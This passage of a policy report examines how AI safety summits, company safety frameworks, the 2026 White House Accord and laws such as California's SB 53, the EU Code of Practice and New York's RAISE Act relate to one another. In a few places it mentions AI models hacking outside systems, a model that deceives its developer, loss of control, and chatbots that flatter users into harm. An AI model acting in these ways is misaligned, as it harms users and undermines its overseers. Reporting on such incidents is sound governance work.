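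Google DeepMind also revised its framework in 2025. It replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversee safety decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also removed its example of a dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI research, and now gives no figure. Under the new version, the company can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or for xAI's. They also point out that a company may simplify its public documents while keeping stricter rules internally, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

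Anthropic made the most important change and explained it at length. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantage, while its rivals continue and the danger remains. METR's policy director called the decision "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, companies might keep accepting slightly more risk without ever reaching a point where anyone objected.

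Anthropic may have stayed closer to the letter of the Seoul pledge than the other two. Signatories could change their approaches if they gave public reasons, and Anthropic did so. But a promise that a company can withdraw by publishing an explanation gives its competitors little reason to hold back.

Anthropic's reasoning is also awkward for defenders of such pledges. Twenty companies had made the same promise, which should have reassured each of them that it would not have to stop alone, but evidently this did not reassure Anthropic enough. It had some grounds for doubt, because by then eight of the twenty had not published a framework, and several others had tied their own caution to what competitors did. Meta's threshold, for instance, applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" an attack, so once one company has released a dangerous model, the next can say that its own adds little.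 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds would penalise careful companies if careless ones went ahead.

Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. But a strong framework does not guarantee careful conduct. OpenAI's framework scored 33%, the second-highest mark in the SaferAI study. Yet in September 2026 The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

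### Scores for the 2023 White House pledges

An earlier set of promises shows how hard it is to infer influence from scores like these. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

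*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

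The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen at zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed description might help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The 17% is therefore a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how well they guard their models.

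High scores are just as hard to interpret. Part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. OpenAI and Apple made the same promises but scored 70 points apart, so something other than signing must explain the gap. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and large developers with an interest in safety would probably have published much of this material anyway. Wang and colleagues also note that the White House created no way to monitor the pledges. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

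Nobody asked the Seoul signatories for such a report. SaferAI's scores have the same limitation as those of Wang and colleagues, because a framework gets the same score whether the company wrote it for the summit or had finished it a year earlier.

### What Seoul probably changed

Publication dates are more useful than scores for judging the Seoul pledge. Seven of the original signatories wrote their first framework after the summit, and all but Naver published it in the first half of February 2025, around the time of the Paris meeting. A company that was merely imitating Anthropic would have had no special reason to publish then. European officials were drafting a code that would ask for similar frameworks, but they did not finish it until July. The six companies almost certainly published when they did because of the Paris deadline.

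It is harder to say whether the companies would have published safety frameworks without the pledge. Laws in Europe and California now require large developers to have them, so the pledge probably brought publication forward by months, not years, for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It may have mattered more to smaller companies such as Naver, Cohere and G42. An email in which an executive asked for a framework in time for the Paris summit would help to confirm that the pledge had an effect, and one that mentioned only European law would count against it.

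Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not provides little evidence of whether the pledge had an effect. Stelling and colleagues mention that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, but the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published one by then either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Outside China, most of the leading developers signed, which leaves almost nobody to compare them with.

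Writing a framework was also fairly easy. It took staff time and gave critics a text to quote, but delaying or abandoning a model would be much harder, and there is no clear evidence that the pledge has led a company to do either. The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos model. The pledge is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic's framework predates the Seoul summit and the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally two months before the decision.

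The companies' safety frameworks have lasted better than the commitments in them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and November 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company takes its framework seriously, but it also means competitors and governments can't rely on this year's rules applying to next year's models.

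### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

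The accord covers how companies organise themselves, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not address how dangerous their models may become. The original page had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table is an assessment of how easily outsiders could check each duty.

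| Deadline | Duty | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Probably only through the auditor |
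| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

In Seoul the companies made one very demanding promise, to stop if a model was too dangerous, but set a date only for the paperwork. The six companies in Washington made smaller promises with a date for each, so they will find it harder to claim that they are still working on them. However, none of their five duties requires them to hold back a model. The Washington accord is as voluntary as the Seoul pledge, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

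Auditors could supply what the Seoul pledge most lacked, a way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues explain that customers, governments and even a company's own directors often cannot tell. An outside reviewer could read internal reports and interview staff, who sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told their managers. Reviews could also show a company that its rivals are being careful, reassurance that Anthropic seems to have lacked. They also carry risks, because a reviewer who sees security arrangements may leak or exploit them. Homewood and colleagues cite a cloud company's employee who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access a bank's data.

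How much an audit shows depends on what the company asks the auditor to do. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking that a company follows its own framework and checking that the framework is good enough. A company with vague rules could easily pass a check of whether it follows them. In the most modest arrangement they describe, an accounting firm compares the company's documents with its framework, the company announces that a review took place, and the findings don't delay any release. A company that hired an accounting firm on those terms by 31 December would have met the deadline.

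The accord requires more change from some signatories than from others. Anthropic had already promised roughly annual outside reviews, though only of whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety. In the SaferAI study, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% or less on both outside audits and board oversight. If those three appoint credible auditors and their boards meet by the end of January, they will have done something their own frameworks did not commit them to.

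Even then, the accord might not be the reason. Companies whose models had been breaking into other people's systems had good cause to hire auditors whatever the White House asked. Microsoft and Amazon may help separate the two explanations, because both signed in Seoul but neither signed the accord. If they appoint auditors over the same winter, the incidents are probably the better explanation. If only the six signatories appoint them, and in the last days of December, the case for crediting the accord will be much like the case for crediting the Seoul pledge with the frameworks of February 2025.

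## How summit language reached European and American law

The companies that signed in Seoul pledged to publish safety frameworks and follow them. California has since made this a legal duty, New York will do the same on 1 January 2027, and the EU has a similar system. The laws' close resemblance to the pledge doesn't show that the summit led to them, because companies wrote the first frameworks before Seoul and a California senator had already proposed making them compulsory. The summits' best-documented contribution came through the International AI Safety Report, which gave California's legislators a description of the dangers but not the idea of regulating frameworks.

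### From company policy to legal duty

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, nobody could punish them for breaking their own rules. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 spread the practice to more companies but was no more enforceable.

The EU's AI Act, a binding law that came into force that August, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety rules. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

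Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025) that September. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table compares both texts with AGORA's copy of the Seoul pledge.

| Duty | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | EU Code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | Change since Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
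| Publish a framework | Publish it by the Paris summit | Give regulators an unredacted copy; publish a summary if the risks require it | Publish it online, with some redactions allowed | Enforceable in California; in the EU, stricter towards regulators but looser towards the public |
| Set thresholds | Set them so that people can tell whether a model has crossed one | Set measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Stricter in the EU, looser in California |
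| Stop if risks are too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Proceed only if risks are acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | No general duty to stop | Stricter in the EU, looser in California |
| Follow the framework | Promise to do so | Carry it out and review compliance at least yearly | Comply or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Enforceable in California; stricter in the EU |
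| Explain changes | Give reasons in public updates | Keep a log of what changed and why | Publish major changes and reasons within 30 days | Stricter in both |
| Report incidents | Work toward sharing information | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter in both |

The EU Code includes the most demanding promise made in Seoul, to stop if a model is too dangerous, but SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a company has to stop only if its own framework commits it to, and it can remove that commitment by publishing the revised framework and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, a change of the kind SB 53 allows.

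SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises nothing specific is difficult to fine for breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Most of the frameworks they examined use hedged language even about decisions as important as pausing development. The EU Code does more to prevent vagueness by requiring measurable tiers. Companies still decide how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to decide in advance, so they can't simply relax the standard when a launch approaches.

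The maximum fine is also small, at one million dollars, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Several violations could bring several fines, and losing a case to the state's attorney general would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company with a valuable model to sell.

In June 2025, New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act with much larger penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after they agreed to amend it. The final version, from March 2026, lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations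 (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions of their own. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, 2026).

### Soft law as a route to hard law

Political scientists call rule-like texts with little or no legal force soft law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call law hard if it is binding and precise and if someone has the authority to interpret and apply it. Law becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it faster, give up less freedom, and learn about an unfamiliar problem before committing themselves. Soft law can lead to hard law, but Abbott and Snidal think it can be useful even if it never does.

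California and the EU strengthened different parts of the Seoul pledge. California made frameworks binding and let the attorney general enforce them, but left companies to choose their thresholds. The EU Code is more precise and has legal weight because the Commission enforces the AI Act behind it. Abbott and Snidal wrote about agreements between states, but their theory fits company pledges fairly well. A voluntary period lets legislators see whether a practice is workable before they require it.

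SB 53's supporters reasoned in much this way. California noted in the act's findings that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some did not report enough. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators before the final vote, quotes Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, as saying that the duty to publish and follow a safety protocol was in line with voluntary commitments companies had already made. The group didn't specify whether it meant the commitments made in Seoul or at the White House, or the companies' own policies.

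### What drafters and legislators cited

The EU's AI Act required those drafting its general-purpose AI code of practice to take international approaches into account. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives standards from AI safety institutes as an example. The final Code tells companies to consider information from the institutes' international network, if the EU's AI Office endorses it for that purpose. This is good evidence that the drafters paid attention to institutions that governments created around the summits, but weaker evidence that they borrowed from the Seoul pledge, which the Code's recitals do not mention.

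The drafters had other models too. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers inspired the AI Act itself. If so, Seoul deserves less credit, but this doesn't weaken the case for convening in general, because the G7 code also came out of meetings between governments.

Bengio and Anderljung, who helped to lead the drafting of the Code, also contributed to the memo in which Velasco and colleagues say that it built on commitments from earlier summits. They knew what the drafters had discussed, but they also had reason to want the summits to look useful. Bengio had wanted regulation from the start, and when he welcomed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, he said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. He could well have carried the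 pledge's ideas into the Code, and an early draft with comments that referred to Seoul would help to confirm this.

In California, the link to Seoul is a group of experts whom Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, after he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Seoul commitments several times, alongside American, G7 and EU measures, and concludes that these approaches leave out crucial elements of transparency. Senator Scott Wiener's office said his bill, SB 53, drew on the report's recommendations, and the bill's co-sponsors matched those recommendations to its provisions.

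The influence of the International AI Safety Report is easier to trace. It divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues state that they "build directly" on it and repeat these categories. They also take from it a list of dangers for which evidence is growing, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Three months later, legislators justified SB 53 by citing risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave the same three examples. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as Wiener's office had quoted the list from the California report. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, so this is a documented path from a summit to the text of a law.

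Summit language reached SB 53's findings, which explain why legislators acted but impose no duties. Tanner and colleagues write that the act's incident-reporting rules also draw on both the International AI Safety Report and the California report. The international report probably helped legislators decide which dangers to cover, since one of the four kinds of reportable incident is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. But the recommendation to set up a reporting system came from the California report, which examined similar systems in medicine and transport.

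The resulting rules leave out some serious incidents. During OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, internal data and credentials were breached at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One participant in a July 2026 policy discussion found AI risks more alarming because of this recent breach. SB 53 might not require a developer to report such a breach. Three of its four categories of reportable incidents involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

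### The claim about Chinese law

Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the same discussion said the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report is one of the few texts to have influenced law in both California and China. But the summary doesn't name any Chinese law, and the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous.

Chinese officials had access to the categories in the International AI Safety Report, because China nominated someone to its advisory panel. But misuse and malfunction are obvious ways to classify the risks of almost any technology, so a Chinese drafter could have arrived at them independently. The third category, "systemic" risks, would be better evidence of borrowing. It includes an unusual mixture of job losses, market concentration, privacy violations and copyright infringement. If a Chinese regulation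 grouped these together under that name, its drafters had probably borrowed from the report. The word "systemic" alone would be weak evidence, because the EU uses it for the dangers of the most capable models.

### Whether the laws copied the summit or the companies

A sceptic could say that the laws resemble the Seoul pledge because the summit's organisers and the legislators both copied the companies' policies, with help from the same small group of experts. The summit would then deserve no credit for the resemblance.

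The group is small. Bengio, Bommasani, Anderljung and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel all worked on both the EU Code and the California report, with Bengio and Anderljung serving as reviewers of the report. Cuéllar was one of the report's three leaders, and his staff at Carnegie had advised the organisers of the Bletchley summit. These experts would probably have given similar advice without the Seoul summit.

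The Seoul summit also can't have given Wiener the idea of making safety protocols compulsory in California, because he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit. The bill would have required safety protocols, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed unreasonable risks of catastrophe.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could look for details that appear in the laws and the Seoul pledge but not in the company policies of 2023. Odd details are the most useful because drafters are unlikely to think of them independently. The best candidate is the rule that a company must explain changes to its framework, which is in all three texts in the table. But a careful drafter could easily have thought of that rule, and it would support the Seoul explanation only if the earlier company policies lacked it.

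Internal drafts and letters would be more convincing evidence, and New York provides a good example. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's SB 53. The final text and fines fit that account. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. No comparable evidence has come to light for Seoul.

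Both explanations could be partly right. The Seoul pledge probably led several companies to publish their first frameworks sooner. Without those frameworks, California's legislators would have had fewer examples to cite in 2025 and more difficulty calling frameworks an industry best practice. Seoul may therefore have helped SB 53 by making frameworks common, even if nobody consulted the Seoul text while drafting the bill.

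### Whether voluntary promises limit later laws

Soft law might also hold legislators back, because a text that companies have already agreed to is the easiest one to adopt, and anything stricter can look extreme. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the co-sponsors of SB 53 told senators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They were trying to win votes and may have exaggerated, but the bill did omit SB 1047's compulsory audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models. For a company that already had a good framework and followed it, SB 53 was fairly shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

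Opposition from industry and the governor explains this better than the Seoul pledge does. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical evidence and adapt to changing technology. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected even to the milder SB 53, complaining of "impractical burdens". A bill that went further would have faced more opposition whether or not companies had signed the Seoul pledge.

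Legislators and drafters also went beyond the Seoul pledge. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, a protection the Seoul text does not mention. The EU Code calls for companies to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk and to give independent evaluators free access. California's law, rather than the Seoul pledge, led New York to lower its penalties. To show that the pledge itself limited later rules, critics would need evidence such as a lobbyist's letter asking legislators to drop a clause because companies had not accepted it in Seoul.

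### Where the laws stand in December 2026

| Law | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission can demand information or access to a model, or order a recall |
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

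The EU dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The effect of the EU rules depends largely on whether the Commission has enough experts to use its powers. When the Code came out, its lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models, which is a tenth of California's, could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the rules for 5 to 15 developers.

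The federal government is threatening the American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. At the federal level, AI safety commitments have mostly remained voluntary. In June 2026 Trump invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but his order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

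On the five tests, the case for crediting Seoul with these laws is moderate in Europe and weak in California. The laws impose costs, since companies face penalties and California's justice department expected to need about $2 million a year to carry out SB 53. They came after the summit, though California was already considering the idea in SB 1047. The EU drafters' testimony is the best evidence linking a law to Seoul, while the wording of SB 53's findings traces to Bletchley. In both places, company policies and overlapping groups of experts could explain most of the resemblance to the summit language. The AI Act already required some rules, so Europe would almost certainly have had them without the summits, which are more likely to have affected the Code's details than its existence.

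It is too early to know whether the laws will last. They will face a harder test when a company wants to release a profitable model that it should hold back under its own framework. In California, the attorney general could then sue the company, unless it had changed the framework first.

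## The Paris, New Delhi and Geneva meetings, where safety was one topic among many

While officials in Europe and California were writing rules that resembled the Seoul pledge, the summits moved on to other subjects. France made investment the main theme in Paris in February 2025. India focused on economic development a year later, and in July 2026 the UN opened a forum to every member state. No government formally withdrew a promise it had made at Bletchley or Seoul, but later hosts stopped mentioning most of them. Work on the promises continued mainly where an organisation already had the staff, money or legal powers to do it.

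### The Paris statement and who refused to sign it

Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

Transformer's *Leaked* published a 30 January draft of the Paris summit statement. Signatories would commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks the draft mentioned were to information integrity. A former employee of the British safety institute said it contained nothing but platitudes. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, but the draft did not mention thresholds.

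Criticism of the leaked draft had no visible effect. The AI Action Summit (2025) issued the final text with about 60 signatories, and its safety paragraph matches the draft word for word. EU officials discussed drafts three times in January and received the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). So the safety wording was already weak a week before the delegates arrived and JD Vance spoke.

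Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported before the speech that the United States was unlikely to sign. The Americans gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher writing for RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final statement leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two. If The Times was right, the organisers met only the demand that was easiest for them to accept, since the summit's French chief, Anne Bouverot, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

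Vance told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to The Spectator's *Read*. Zvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* also quotes him advising them to ask whether safety rules requested by a dominant company would help the public or the company. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, he was telling them to assume that the companies were too biased to believe.

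Britain also refused to sign, saying the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government agreed with much of the text and denied following the Americans. But a year later Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which says even less about both subjects. This suggests that Britain's stated objection was not its full reason for refusing, although ministers may by then have stopped expecting summits to deal with security.

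### How the programme treated earlier work

Ó hÉigeartaigh says the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, and the final statement doesn't mention the report. He also describes presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* goes further, saying the programme excluded any follow-up on the frameworks due under the Seoul commitments.

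On the first morning of the Paris summit, a Japanese vice-minister and a Cohere executive sat on a panel that discussed progress on the Seoul commitments, according to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). But CSIS found that none of the companies presented its safety framework at the summit itself, and that they used the stage to show new products instead.

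Zvi thinks the summit did harm and calls it "centrally coordination against AI Safety". He cites the EU's withdrawal of a planned AI liability law as another sign of retreat, but the timing alone doesn't show that the summit caused it. But Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, approved of the shift away from AI safety, even though they thought the summit had missed an opportunity. An eTrade for all article called Paris a success that brought clarity to the debate. People who had found Bletchley too narrow could reasonably count the shift as progress.

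### New Delhi's broader declaration

India organised its five-day summit around seven themes, including skills, energy, science and access to computing. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts this focus on development with the earlier summits' attention to frontier risks.

The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsers of its declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy. As in Paris, officials had almost finished the wording before the meeting. A draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is nearly identical to the final version.

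Wide support for such a text is weak evidence of agreement among its endorsers. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, used his speech in New Delhi to reject centralised oversight of AI. His government could endorse the declaration without changing that position because the declaration proposed no oversight.

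Companies made new voluntary commitments to publish anonymised usage statistics, so that researchers could study the effects on jobs, and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Indian developers, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Better testing in other languages could improve safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither commitment deals with the severe risks covered by the Seoul pledge or calls for frameworks from the companies that missed the Seoul deadline.

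Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of those discussions reached the official outcome.

### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to carry out part of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. Governments use it to exchange experience and look for common approaches. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials wanted it to complement other forums rather than centralise governance, and that military AI is outside its mandate.

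Most but not all countries attended the first session. Tanner and colleagues say all 193 member states took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

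The UN's scientific panel released its first report a few days earlier. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in this preliminary report that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. According to Tanner and colleagues, one of the panel's main findings was that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

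Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave the top rank to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The split is unsurprising because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but nearly all could use more computing power and trained staff. The other groups chose to write in, so their ranking isn't a survey of public opinion. The two priorities also overlap, because a government without technical experts can't check a company's claim that its model is safe. Still, the ranking helps explain why safety takes up less of the agenda as more governments join. If each government presses for its first priority, the meeting will spend much of its time on capacity.

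However, some participants in the policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the panel's report had extended the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract.

### Small meetings and large ones

Chatham House argues that a summit with so many agendas cannot produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It proposes that smaller groups of experts or neighbouring countries develop and test solutions first. Countries that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results, and large summits could later adopt them. Chatham House calls this approach "splintering to scale".

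Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar view after Paris. He thinks that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them, and that the US government would accept a narrow security agenda more easily. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who wrote RUSI's article on an AI safety winter, suggest splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for the public benefits of AI.

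Paris and New Delhi don't clearly support this argument. Officials had finished the declarations beforehand, so the crowds can't have diluted them. The number of governments that had to agree may have mattered, but the hosts' wish to attract business and the change of administration in Washington also mattered. All of these changed between Seoul and Paris, so comparing the two summits can't isolate the effect of size. Large summits also attract small meetings. CSIS counted around 100 side events in Paris, some on loss of control, and many of the specialists might not have travelled there without the main event.

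Defenders of wide membership reply that a few rich countries have no right to make rules for everyone. The ITU says countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most governance so far, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Governments left out of a small group can also ignore its rules. This matters for open-weight models because a criminal can download one in a country outside the group.

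But powerful countries can ignore a wide forum too, as the low-level American presence in Geneva suggests. The best size for a forum probably depends on the problem. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models therefore depends mostly on two governments. Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs many more governments, because a buyer refused in one country can try another.

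### What happened to the earlier promises

| Earlier promise | In the Paris and New Delhi declarations | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at Bletchley would study severe risks together | Neither declaration mentions severe risks | The International AI Safety Report continued, and the UN created its panel |
| Governments in Seoul would work on risk thresholds before Paris | Missing from both | Experts discussed thresholds at a side event, and the EU Code requires companies to set risk tiers |
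| Companies in Seoul would publish safety frameworks | Paris "notes" the commitments; New Delhi omits them | Twelve of twenty companies published one |
| UN members in 2024 would start a dialogue and a scientific panel | Paris reaffirms this; New Delhi omits it | Both were working by July 2026 |

The thresholds are the clearest case of a promise that governments quietly ignored. The OECD and the British institute scheduled a session on them three days before the Paris summit, so some officials were still interested, but experts can discuss thresholds without any government adopting them.

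France shows more clearly than the United States how little a declaration can bind a government. American policy changed after an election, but Macron was president both when France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm and when his own summit left it out. France faced no obvious penalty. The institutes, the safety report and the EU Code held up better when the political mood changed because they did not depend on the next host's support.

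Judged by the five tests, none of the three meetings achieved much on safety. France and China announced new AI safety bodies around the time of the Paris summit, but Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, says the French one mainly combined existing organisations without new resources and the Chinese one was a consortium of eight institutions. Neither seems to have taken much money or effort to set up. Companies also published safety frameworks that month, but they did so to meet the deadline set in Seoul, and almost any prominent meeting on those dates might have worked equally well as the deadline.

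The commitments companies made in New Delhi could pass the first two tests if a company published figures it had kept private, or delayed a product that failed evaluations in another language. But a company that already does this work would not have to change anything.

The UN panel has the clearest origin, since member states asked for it in the Global Digital Compact. Paris deserves little credit for the panel, because its signatories only repeated a commitment from the year before. Nobody has yet shown that a government changed a policy because of the panel's report, though five months is a short time. The panel has a three-year remit and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and governments will have to renew the mandate for the meetings to continue.

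## Unofficial and official talks between the United States and China

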